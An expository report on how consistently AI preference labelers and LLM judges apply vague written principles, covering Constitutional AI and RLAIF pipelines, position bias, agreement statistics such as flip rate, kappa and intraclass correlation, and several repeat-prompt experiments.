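# How consistently AI preference labelers apply vague written principles

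## How a language model turns a written principle into a preference label

An AI preference labeler is a language model that reads a written principle and two candidate answers to the same user message, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. Developers use these choices to train AI assistants. If the labeler would have chosen differently on another day, or with the two answers in the other order, the assistant is trained on a label that depends partly on chance.

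The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. This typically takes tens of thousands of human comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had people compare responses for helpfulness and a language model compare them for harmfulness. The only human guidance on harm was 16 short principles and a handful of worked examples. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) later trained assistants at Google on each kind of label and found that human evaluators liked the results about equally for summaries and helpful dialogue. They estimated that the model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

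### The feedback stage, step by step

Constitutional AI starts with supervised training, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers and a fresh model learns from the rewrites. To begin the feedback stage, Bai and colleagues gave this newly trained model 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour and had it write two responses to each.

For each pair of responses, the pipeline picked one of the 16 principles at random and wrote a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, the principle, the two responses labeled (A) and (B), and the closing words "The answer is:". Under one principle, for instance, the labeler had to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A few solved examples of the same task came before the question. The labeler was an ordinary pretrained language model, which continues the text it is given,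 and its continuation of the question served as its choice.

The verdicts then became training data for a reward model, which gives any single response a numerical score. Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on a mix of 182,831 machine-made comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. In the last step, the policy (the assistant under training) wrote responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely. At this stage, the labeler's interpretation of the principle affected the policy only through these scores.

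The recipe calls for one comparison per prompt, so the labeler judges each pair under one principle, with the responses in one order. The principle is drawn at random, so a pair could have received a different label under another one. The designers wanted this variety because they found that spreading the labels over 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using a single principle. But because the labeler judges each pair only once, the pipeline cannot detect whether labels vary under the same principle.

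### Soft labels and hard labels

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a separate step picks one. Suppose that after "The answer is:" the labeler gives probability 0.35 to "A" and 0.15 to "B", and spreads the rest over other tokens. Dividing each of these two probabilities by their sum gives 0.7 and 0.3, a pair called a soft label. Bai and colleagues computed their labels this way, and Lee and colleagues did the same with the tokens "1" and "2".

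A hard label records only which response the labeler preferred. A developer can get one by rounding the soft label, or by letting the labeler write its answer and reading the choice from the text.

Given the same prompt, a model returns the same probabilities on every call, apart from tiny numerical differences, but its sampled answers can vary. If a labeler gives "A" a probability of 0.7, a developer who reads the probabilities sees 0.7 every time and may conclude that the labeler is perfectly steady, while a developer who samples text gets "A" in about seven calls out of ten and "B" in the other three. The labeler is equally undecided in both cases. Always choosing the likeliest token, which engineers call greedy decoding, makes the text repeatable too, but the answer is then the same whether the probability of "A" is 0.51 or 0.99. The probabilities also vary between calls when the labeler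 writes out its reasoning before answering, because the reasoning is sampled text. This reasoning tends to push the final probabilities close to 0 or 1.

The choice of label changes what the reward model learns to imitate. Lee and colleagues trained theirs with a cross-entropy loss. If *p* is the soft label for one response and *q* is the probability that the reward model assigns to the same response winning, the loss on that pair is

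−[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)], with *q* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂)),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the reward model's scores for the two responses. The loss is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A soft label of 0.7 therefore pulls the scores towards a gap of about 0.85, and a label of 0.5 pulls them together. A hard label sets *p* to 1, for which no finite gap is large enough, so the reward model gets the same push from a coin-toss verdict as from an obvious one.

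### What makes a principle vague

A principle is vague when, for many pairs of responses, its wording doesn't settle which one it favours. The *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reprints the 58 principles Anthropic wrote for its assistant Claude, which include good examples. Principle 48 favours the response suggesting that the assistant is "cautious and happy to be conservative". *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) rewords it as an instruction to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Principle 55 prefers whichever response is "less risky for humanity in the long run". Most pairs of answers that an assistant might give carry no obvious long-run risk to humanity, and the principle doesn't specify which risks count or over how many years.

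A labeler can apply a principle such as "choose the response that does not reveal the user's address" just by checking each response for an address. Number 10 on Anthropic's list, which concerns personal, private or confidential information about other people, comes fairly close to this.

A principle can be vague because the scope of a word is unclear. He and colleagues point out that a model told to "minimize harm" might count only physical injury, might include emotional and reputational damage, or might switch between the two. A principle can also be vague because it sets two goals that can conflict. One of the original 16 tells the labeler to pick the less harmful response while avoiding any that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", but doesn't specify how to weigh harm against preachiness. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and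 colleagues (2026) argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule either, because someone or something still has to decide which principle takes priority when two conflict, and that in practice the model does this silently.

Making a vague principle precise is harder than it looks. He and colleagues built an automatic rewriting procedure and applied it to a broad rule about respecting everyone's privacy, reputation, family and property. One rewrite names specific forbidden items: names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and social security numbers. But it ends with a vague ban on any action that could "reasonably be expected" to harm those rights.

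A precise principle can also give a labeler no basis for choosing. If neither response contains an address, the address principle favours neither, but the format that Bai and colleagues used offers only (A) and (B), so something other than the principle must decide the label. Clifford and colleagues let their models answer "not applicable" and found that automatically generated principles were often either so narrow that they hardly ever applied or so broad that the model had to supply the missing criteria.

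Vague wording is sometimes deliberate, because broad standards cover cases that nobody foresaw, and some developers now openly prefer them. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind Claude's intended values, arguing that models should learn to apply broad principles instead of mechanically following specific rules. It kept fixed rules for a few high-stakes behaviours. Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, so how consistently a model applies broad language still matters, as it did with the one-line principles of 2022.

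### A worked example

Suppose a user asks whether to drive an old car 600 miles this weekend. Response 1 gives a checklist (tyres, oil, coolant, brakes) and says to go. Response 2 says to see a mechanic first. Under the principle, the labeler should prefer the response that shows more caution.

There is a case for either response. Sending the user to a mechanic is the more conservative advice, but a careful checklist is also cautious and may help a user who was going to drive anyway more. The probabilities below are for a hypothetical labeler and are made up for illustration.

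| Order shown | Probability of choosing response 1 (checklist) | Probability of choosing response 2 (mechanic) | Hard labels in ten sampled calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist first | 0.7 | 0.3 | about 7 for the checklist, 3 for the mechanic |
| Mechanic first | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 5 for each |

Each response gains 0.2 from being shown first. This is position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of its place in the order. A pipeline that makes one call per pair stores only one line of this table, or a label sampled from that line, so the reward model is trained without the result from the other order. Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which here would give the checklist response 0.6.

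### Three tests of consistency

Researchers can test such a labeler in three ways. They can *ask again* with the identical prompt and compare the verdicts, *swap* the order of the two responses, or *reword* the principle while trying to keep its meaning, for example by replacing "shows more caution" with "is more careful". In the road-trip case, asking again reveals the uncertainty only if the developer samples text. Swapping changes the underlying probability from 0.7 to 0.5, so its effect also appears in soft labels. We can't predict the effect of rewording from the table, because it depends on how the labeler responds to the new phrase.

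*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) defines the same three tests for human annotators (temporal, order and framing consistency) and gives a diagnosis for each failure. Annotators who change their answer over time probably had no settled opinion. Those who change it when the order changes probably did the task badly or settled for the first passable answer. Those who change it when the framing changes are forming a preference on the spot. These diagnoses apply only loosely to language models. A person asked twice may have forgotten, become tired or reconsidered, but when a model receives the identical prompt in a fresh call, only the random sampling differs.

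### Consistency is not correctness

A labeler can give the same verdict across repeats, response orders and wordings of the principle and still be wrong. One that always chose the longer response would pass all three tests while ignoring the principle. These tests compare a labeler's verdicts only with one another, so measuring correctness requires an outside standard, usually human choices.

Lee and colleagues report "AI labeler alignment", the share of pairs on which the labeler and the human annotator prefer the same response. Their best labeler reached 78% on summaries, against an estimated 73–77% agreement between human annotators. The calculation first rounds each soft label to a winner, so 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. For summaries, they also kept only pairs on which the human annotator had expressed high confidence, which excluded many of the close calls where a labeler is most likely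 to be inconsistent. A labeler can therefore score high on this measure and still be quite inconsistent on other pairs.

A labeler must be consistent to be reliably correct, but consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. If the road-trip labeler samples hard labels and sees the responses in random order, it chooses the checklist 60% of the time. It can therefore match people on this pair at most 60% of the time if they prefer the checklist, and at most 40% if they prefer the mechanic. Under a vague principle, people may also disagree about which response is better, so there may be no agreed answer for the labeler to match.

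### Where the measurements come from

Most published measurements of consistency come from judges, language models that grade or compare outputs for evaluation, rather than from labelers inside training pipelines. Judges do the same task as labelers, but their verdicts are used differently and the set-ups often differ too. He and colleagues used judges that answered yes or no about a single response, with greedy decoding, and measured disagreement between models or between styles of interpretation. Clifford and colleagues had models apply principles to existing collections of human preferences, outside any training run. When the same model judged the same principle applicable on two runs, it favoured the same response 80.5% of the time. They argue that this instability should also worry developers who train on principles, because it shows where the instructions are underspecified, but they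 did not train an assistant to test this.

How well a finding about AI judges applies to AI labelers depends on what was tested. If a judge gives different text answers when asked the same question repeatedly, a pipeline that reads token probabilities will show this only as soft labels near one half. Sensitivity to order and wording changes the probabilities, so it can affect the reward model whether the developer stores hard or soft labels.

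## Ways to measure whether a labeler agrees with itself

Suppose a labeler picks response 1 with probability *p* each time it receives a certain prompt, independently of its other calls. Its consistency with itself on that prompt then depends only on *p*, but researchers summarise *p* in several ways, often under similar names. They developed or borrowed nearly all of these measures for judges, but the arithmetic is the same for labelers.

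### Flip rate, disagreement and entropy

The *flip rate* is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the majority. It approaches 1 − max(*p*, 1 − *p*) as the number of runs grows.

*Run-to-run disagreement* is the chance that two separate runs pick different responses. Either run could pick response 1 while the other picks response 2, so the chance is 2*p*(1 − *p*).

*Entropy* measures how spread out the verdicts are. In bits, it equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

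Some researchers instead run each prompt three times and count the pairs on which all three verdicts match, which happens with probability *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³.

| *p* | Flip rate | Run-to-run disagreement | Three runs fail to match | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 42% | 63% | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% | 27% | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% | 3% | 0.08 |

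A labeler that picks the same response with probability *p* = 0.9 has a flip rate of 10%, but two of its runs disagree 18% of the time and three of its runs fail to match 27% of the time. Readers can't compare published rates without knowing which definition each study used. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses the flip rate. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) counts disagreeing pairs of runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports, among other measures, how often three runs match. A developer who reads token probabilities can compute all three measures from a single call if the labeler doesn't write out its reasoning first.

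Allowing ties as a third verdict raises the maximum flip rate from 50% to 67% and the maximum entropy from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. Yagubyan allowed ties, and the flip rate on one question was 56%, above the two-verdict limit. With ties, run-to-run disagreement becomes one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the three verdicts.

An average disagreement rate over many response pairs gives only a range for the average flip rate. If *F* is the average flip rate and *D* the average run-to-run disagreement, then with two verdicts *D* always lies between *F* and 2*F*(1 − *F*). Clifford and colleagues found 80.5% agreement between two runs of the same model, which means a *D* of 19.5% and a flip rate between about 11% and 19.5%. The flip rate would be 11% if the model were equally unsure about every pair, with *p* near 0.89, and 19.5% if it chose at random on 39% of the pairs and always gave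 the same verdict on the rest. A developer would probably treat these cases differently, because filtering out a minority of pairs could remove all the noise only in the second case.

### Separating a changed prompt from chance

Suppose a researcher now swaps the two responses or rewords the principle. The labeler picks response 1 with probability *p* before the change and *q* after it. One run from each condition will disagree with probability

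*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*.

Some of this disagreement would occur even if the change had no effect, because the labeler also disagrees with itself within each condition. The average of the two within-condition rates is

½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] = *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*².

Subtracting the second quantity from the first leaves *p*² + *q*² − 2*pq* = (*p* − *q*)², so the extra disagreement the change causes equals the square of the shift in probability.

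In the road-trip example, the labeler chooses the checklist with probability 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. Two runs with different orders disagree 50% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50). Two runs with the same order disagree 42% of the time when the checklist comes first and 50% when it comes second, an average of 46%. Order therefore accounts for only 4 percentage points of the disagreement, which is the square of the 0.2 difference between the two probabilities. Reporting only the 50% figure would make the labeler seem far more sensitive to order than it is.

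Squaring also makes real shifts look small. A shift of 0.3 adds nine percentage points of disagreement, but a shift of 0.1 adds only one. Averaging over many pairs hides how the shifts are distributed. An average excess of 0.04 could mean that every pair shifts by 0.2, or that 4% of pairs reverse completely and the rest don't move.

Randomising the response order on every repeat mixes the effect of order with chance variation. In the road-trip case, the labeler would then choose the checklist 60% of the time, for a flip rate of 40% and a run-to-run disagreement of 0.48. Order accounts for 0.02 of that disagreement, which is half of (*p* − *q*)², because two runs have different orders only half the time. Yagubyan randomised the order across 50 repeats, so the flip rates in that study include any effect of order.

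Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, extend this breakdown to many wordings, each in both orders. They split total disagreement into four parts: chance variation between calls, wording, order, and an interaction between wording and order. The interaction matters when one wording makes a judge favor the response shown first and another makes it favor the response shown second equally strongly, because the average effect of order is then zero even though order matters under each wording.

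### Subtracting a repeat baseline

When a study records only text verdicts, researchers have to rerun the identical prompt to estimate how often the verdict changes by chance. Weng and colleagues asked judges whether an AI agent's recorded actions were safe or unsafe under a written policy, then reworded the policy and asked again. Their *excess flip rate* is the share of cases in which the verdict changed, minus the share of disagreeing pairs among three identical reruns. Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable of their four main judges, but its verdicts differed on 6.8% of identical reruns and its average excess was only 1.1%.

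Their baseline repeats only the original wording, which changes the result. The expected excess becomes

*p* + *q* − 2*pq* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*).

In the road-trip case, this gives 0.08 if the researcher treats "checklist first" as the original and zero if the original is "mechanic first". The excess can also be negative. For example, it is −0.08 if rewording makes a labeler more decisive, moving it from 0.7 to 0.9. Repeating both conditions removes the problem, because the average of the two one-sided results is (*p* − *q*)².

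The baseline should also use the same kind of comparison as the figure it corrects. Weng and colleagues describe the majority verdict of the three reruns as each item's anchor. If wording has no effect on a labeler with *p* = 0.9, a single run disagrees with such an anchor about 12% of the time, while two single runs disagree with each other 18% of the time. A researcher who counts flips against the anchor and subtracts the disagreement between single runs therefore subtracts too much.

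*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures a judge's agreement between two wordings of a prompt and subtracts its agreement with itself on repeats of the identical prompt, which the paper calls the judge's reproducibility ceiling. A negative difference means that rewording lowers agreement. When the repeats cover both wordings and there are two possible verdicts, the expected difference is −(*p* − *q*)², where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the judge gives a particular verdict under the first and second wordings.

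A very noisy labeler can look insensitive to wording under any of these methods. A two-wording model from Feng and colleagues shows why. If a labeler leans slightly towards response 1 under one wording and equally slightly towards response 2 under another, it might pick response 1 in 62% of calls under the first wording and 38% under the second. The excess is then only about 0.06, even though the labeler's preference reverses. If the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, drops from 1 to 0.2, the leanings stay the same, but the percentages become 92% and 8% and the excess rises to 0.72.

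In general, the excess can't be larger than 1 − 2*W*, where *W* is the average disagreement within the two conditions. The labeler at temperature 1 disagrees with itself 47% of the time, so its excess can be at most six points.

Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result when the judge agrees with itself on less than 90% of repeats. They adopted this rule after a pilot in which a wrongly set parameter made the judge so noisy that the wording effect disappeared. They acknowledge that the rule isn't neutral, because it filters results by self-agreement, one of the two numbers subtracted to calculate the wording effect. Without the rule, their largest average effect, on ratings of how coherent a summary is, shrinks from 18.1 to 15.8 percentage points.

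Too few repeats can cause the opposite error. If *p* and *q* are estimated separately from a handful of runs, the squared difference between the estimates includes chance variation as well as any real effect. With *R* runs in each condition, this adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*R* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*R* on average. In the road-trip case, three runs per order would give an average of about 0.19, nearly five times the true 0.04.

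Feng and colleagues avoid inflating the measured effect of wording by estimating each condition's noise only from agreement between distinct calls, which requires at least two calls per condition. They tested the method by sending one judge identical prompts under different labels, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. Raw agreement can also mislead about the direction of a change. When they lowered one judge's temperature, its agreement across wordings rose from 0.57 to 0.71, but the corrected effect of wording grew from 0.011 to 0.054.

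Measuring whether a labeler agrees with itself takes more than one call per item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a benchmark's noise floor can't be computed from one run per item.

### Agreement beyond luck

A labeler that nearly always gives the same verdict will agree with itself often, whatever it is reading. Chance-corrected measures compare the observed agreement with the agreement that luck would produce. Cohen's kappa is

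κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected if two raters used each verdict as often as they do now, but at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck.

Most response pairs contain no address, so a labeler applying the principle about not revealing the user's address will usually declare a tie if it can. Here are invented results for 100 pairs, each labeled twice.

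| | Run 2: tie | Run 2: picks a winner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: tie | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Run 1: picks a winner | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The runs agree on 92 of the 100 pairs, but two raters who each declared a tie at random 94% of the time would agree on 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of pairs. Kappa is (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. The low value reflects a real inconsistency, since at least one run found a winner on ten pairs and both did so on only two. If the labeler had declared ties and winners equally often, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

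Cohen's kappa assumes exactly two raters, each with their own labeling tendencies, and treats all disagreements as equally serious. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters but assumes that every item has the same number of verdicts. It calculates chance agreement from the pooled frequencies of all verdicts, which suits repeated runs better than Cohen's version because runs of one labeler share the same tendencies.

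Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be calculated even when some verdicts are missing. The researcher must choose how much each disagreement counts, so that on a five-point scale a gap of one can count for less than a gap of three, and this choice affects the result. Haldar and Hockenmaier use alpha to measure a judge's agreement with itself, treating its three runs as three raters. For the table above, with every disagreement counted equally, alpha is also about 0.29.

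All three measures depend on which pairs the researcher picked as well as on the labeler. If every verdict is a tie, they are undefined, because chance alone would produce perfect agreement. They also don't separate the effect of wording from the labeler's noise. Weng and colleagues note that a noisy judge can produce a low kappa between two wordings even when rewording has hardly any effect.

Raw agreement and kappa are comparable only when they cover the same items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge, a gap they attribute to chance agreement. The judge with the highest kappa had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Chance agreement would have to be 69% to explain that gap by itself, compared with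 50% for two equally common verdicts. The raw figure leaves out items that people called ties, so the gap probably comes partly from comparing different sets of items.

### Measures built for scores

Some judges score each response instead of choosing between two. The strictest test of their consistency is whether the score repeats exactly. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports the share of responses that receive the same integer three times on a scale from 0 to 100, so 84, 84 and 85 count as inconsistent.

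The intraclass correlation is more forgiving. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses:

ICC = σ²(responses) / [σ²(responses) + σ²(runs) + σ²(error)].

The runs term covers differences in overall harshness between runs. Yagubyan uses ICC(2,1), which includes this term. ICC(3,1) leaves it out and treats the runs as the only ones of interest. Fresh calls to the same model should not differ systematically in overall harshness, so the choice probably matters little here. Both versions assume that scores are evenly spaced and that the noise is about equally large for every response.

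The intraclass correlation depends heavily on how much the responses vary in quality. If a judge's noise has a standard deviation of 1 point and response quality has a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. If the responses are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation for the same judge is only 0.2. Yagubyan deliberately chose close pairs, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which tends to lower the correlation.

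McDonald's omega comes from psychological testing, where it measures whether the questions on a test all reflect one underlying trait. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, treat 100 repeated judgments as the questions:

ω = (Σλᵢ)² / [(Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢᵢ + 2Σθᵢⱼ].

Here λᵢ is how strongly run *i* reflects the judge's underlying "true" judgment, θᵢᵢ is the variance of that run's error, and θᵢⱼ is the covariance between the errors of two runs. The method assumes that errors add to the true judgment without depending on it, that errors in different runs are unrelated, and that all runs reflect a single underlying judgment. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty asked their judges to pick the best of five responses, labeled A to E. Additive errors make little sense for these labels, because E isn't further from A than B is.

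Omega measures the reliability of the combined result of all the runs, so it rises as runs are added. If a single run has a reliability of 0.2, 100 such runs combined have an omega of 0.96. A high omega therefore doesn't show that any single verdict is trustworthy. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports an omega of 0.996 over ten runs of a judge that scored how far AI sellers coordinated. If all ten runs were equally reliable, each had a reliability of about 0.96, so the judge was consistent from run to run.

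Item response theory, the method behind many standardised tests, tries to separate the quality of a response from the behaviour of the judge. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a version for ratings called the graded response model. The probability that a response of hidden quality θ gets a score of at least *k* is

1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − βₖ)).

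Choi and colleagues test a judge by adding typos, line breaks and synonyms to its prompt. Their model gives each version of the prompt its own α, which is how sharply scores rise with quality, and its own score thresholds βₖ, but keeps the quality of each response the same. They call a judge consistent if a measure of how tightly each score groups responses of similar quality varies by less than 10% across the versions. They also require a "marginal reliability" above 0.7, meaning that more than 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflects real differences between responses.

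The model assumes that every wording measures the same quality, which may be false for a vague principle. If "shows more caution" makes a judge look for warnings and "is more careful" makes it look for accuracy, the model can only represent that difference as a change in thresholds or as noise.

### How many repeats are enough

Three repeats give little information about any single response pair. The flip rate can only be 0% or 33%, and even three matching verdicts are weak evidence of consistency, because three coin tosses would all match one time in four. The table shows the effect of more repeats when there are two possible verdicts.

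| Repeats | Chance of seeing no flip when *p* = 0.9 | Standard error of the estimate of *p* when *p* = 0.9 | Average flip rate found for a pure coin toss (true value 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 17 points | 25% |
| 10 | 35% | 9.5 points | 38% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.2 points | 44% |

The last column shows a bias in the flip rate. Whichever verdict leads in the sample counts as the majority, so small samples make undecided labelers look steadier than they are. Run-to-run disagreement, averaged over distinct pairs of runs, is unbiased with two or more repeats.

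Even 50 repeats often can't show which response a labeler prefers when the preference is slight. Yagubyan notes that one response must win at least 33 of 50 runs before a standard test rules out chance. A labeler that truly prefers a response 60% of the time reaches 33 wins in only about a quarter of such experiments. With ten repeats, one response must win at least nine, and with three repeats, even three wins are not enough.

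Averages over many pairs need far fewer repeats than estimates for individual pairs. With 500 pairs, three runs each and *p* = 0.9 for every pair, the estimate of run-to-run disagreement would be 18%, give or take 1.3 points. Similarly, when Weng and colleagues doubled their reruns from three to six, their baseline moved by at most 0.4 points, and Haldar and Hockenmaier saw no significant change in alpha with up to ten runs. A study with three repeats can therefore measure a labeler's overall instability, but it can't reliably identify which pairs are unstable.

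### Why a stable labeler can still be wrong

A statistic computed only from a labeler's own verdicts cannot show how often those verdicts are correct. If every verdict were reversed, so that each winner became the loser, the labeler's flip rate, run-to-run disagreement, entropy, kappa and alpha would all stay the same. But a labeler that had matched the correct answer 90% of the time would now match it 10% of the time. Reversing a judge's score scale also leaves its intraclass correlation unchanged.

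Judges can be highly repeatable and still have an obvious fault. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose agreement with their own reruns was at least 0.95, although the answer in one position won more than 60% of their comparisons. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which used judges to score models' answers for misalignment, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.977 across three runs of Claude Haiku 4.5. Alpha between that judge and another model was only 0.627, so at least one of the two was wrong fairly often.

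Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, studied the problem using 210 short science answers, written so that the correct verdict on every checklist line was known. Zhu computed KR-20, a relative of omega for yes-or-no verdicts, which measures how well the checklist lines agree with one another. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts, about 5% of which were wrong, and 0.523 for the correct ones. When Zhu simulated other sets of answers with the judge's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Zhu concludes that any claim about the judge itself requires either known correct labels or a deliberate change to the judge's instructions.

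## Experiments that repeat the same prompt

### Applying a written principle more than once

Clifford and colleagues ran the repeat experiment closest to preference labeling. Their models applied one-line principles to pairs of responses, outside any training run, and could answer "not applicable", which also covered ties. To produce the principles, a language model looked at pairs that people had judged and proposed rules that might explain their choices, such as "Select the response that provides a conclusive and meaningful resolution" or "Select the response that uses bullet points for clarity". The first is about as vague as Anthropic's principle on caution, but most of the paper's examples concern style and content, not safety.

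Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1) each supplied ten principles, and every model applied all 60 to pairs from three preference datasets.

| Agreement on | Same model, repeated runs | Two different models |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the principle applies | 87.0% | 82.8% |
| Which response it favours, if both say it applies | 80.5% | 72.2% |

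The paper's introduction gives the last figure as 73.0%, but its results section reports that number for a second set of principles, which an automatic procedure had filtered and rewritten. The difference is smaller than the margin of error of about two points.

The researchers conclude that a substantial part of the disagreement between models comes from real differences in how they interpret a principle. Two models disagree on 27.8% of votes and a model disagrees with itself on 19.5%, so real differences account for roughly 8.3 points, or 30% of the disagreement between models. Chance variation within each model would produce the other 70%. The 8.3-point excess is an average squared difference in probability, so two models typically differ by about 0.29 (the square root of 0.083) in how likely they are to favour a given response. These estimates are rough because the two percentages may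 cover slightly different cases.

Some models agreed with each other almost as often as a model agreed with itself. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o cast the same vote 79.9% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano, which the researchers describe as the weakest of the six, agreed with any other model at most 67.1% of the time on the original principles.

Two runs can agree on applicability 87.0% of the time and still often disagree about which pairs a principle applies to, because most of these principles rarely apply. In the researchers' lists, the average principle applied to between 7% and 26% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Suppose each run finds a principle applicable to 15% of pairs and the two runs disagree on 13%. Both runs then find it applicable to 8.5% of pairs, and exactly one run does for another 13%. So when one run finds that the principle applies, the other often doesn't.

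The 80.5% figure leaves out pairs on which the labeler can't settle whether the principle is relevant. A labeler that must choose (A) or (B) has to label those pairs too, so with the same principles it would probably contradict itself on more than 19.5% of pairs.

### Most pairs are stable and a few are close to a coin toss

Clifford and colleagues report only averages, but Yagubyan repeated each comparison enough times to examine individual pairs. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two responses to each of 29 questions 50 times, at the default temperature of 1. The prompt asked which response was better but gave no principle like those in a constitution.

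The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. Each judge had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%. When the questions are sorted by their average flip rate across the two judges, the 14 lowest average 2.9% and the 15 highest average 23.6%.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary pairs, because Yagubyan's pairs were close in quality. When the judges scored each response separately on a ten-point scale, their average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 points (GPT-4o-mini) and 0.36 points (GPT-4.1-mini), while a single score typically varied by about 0.6 points between runs. Many of the comparisons were therefore near-ties by the judges' own scores, but the judges usually still picked a winner.

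Other features of the study limit what we can conclude from it:

- Both judges are small models from OpenAI.
- The flip rates seem higher for coding, writing and reasoning than for factual knowledge. But each category has only two to four questions, and the differences between categories were not statistically significant.
- The order of the two responses changed at random between trials, so the flip rates include any position bias.
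- The highest flip rate, the 56% that ties made possible, came from a reasoning question on which the most common verdict received 22 of 50 votes.

Near-ties may also explain some of the instability Yagubyan found when changing the prompt template. The original template began by telling the model it was an impartial judge, while the alternative asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and added step-by-step instructions. Each judge compared ten of the pairs 20 times under each template, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes could be chance, because a judge that prefers one response 60% of the time will produce different majorities in two batches of 20 votes about 30% of the time, even with an identical prompt. Yagubyan did not run a second batch under the same template to measure this.

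*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), a Google study, provides much more data on how instability is spread across pairs of answers. Four judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer on two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard (5,000 comparisons) and AlpacaEval 2 (8,050 comparisons). Each judge ran each comparison ten times at temperature zero, with the responses in the same order. Sonnet 4.6 did not finish AlpacaEval, so its results there are missing. The paper's "flip rate" is the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which this report calls run-to-run disagreement.

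| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's main judge, gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time.

The instability is concentrated in a minority of comparisons that are close to undecided. If it were spread evenly, every comparison would return its majority verdict with probability 0.975, which gives 4.9% disagreement between two runs. About 23% of comparisons would then change verdict at least once in ten runs, and nearly nine out of ten of those would have only one dissenting run. Ayyagari found that fewer comparisons changed verdict. Only 26% of those that did had a single dissenting run, and half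 split 7–3 or closer.

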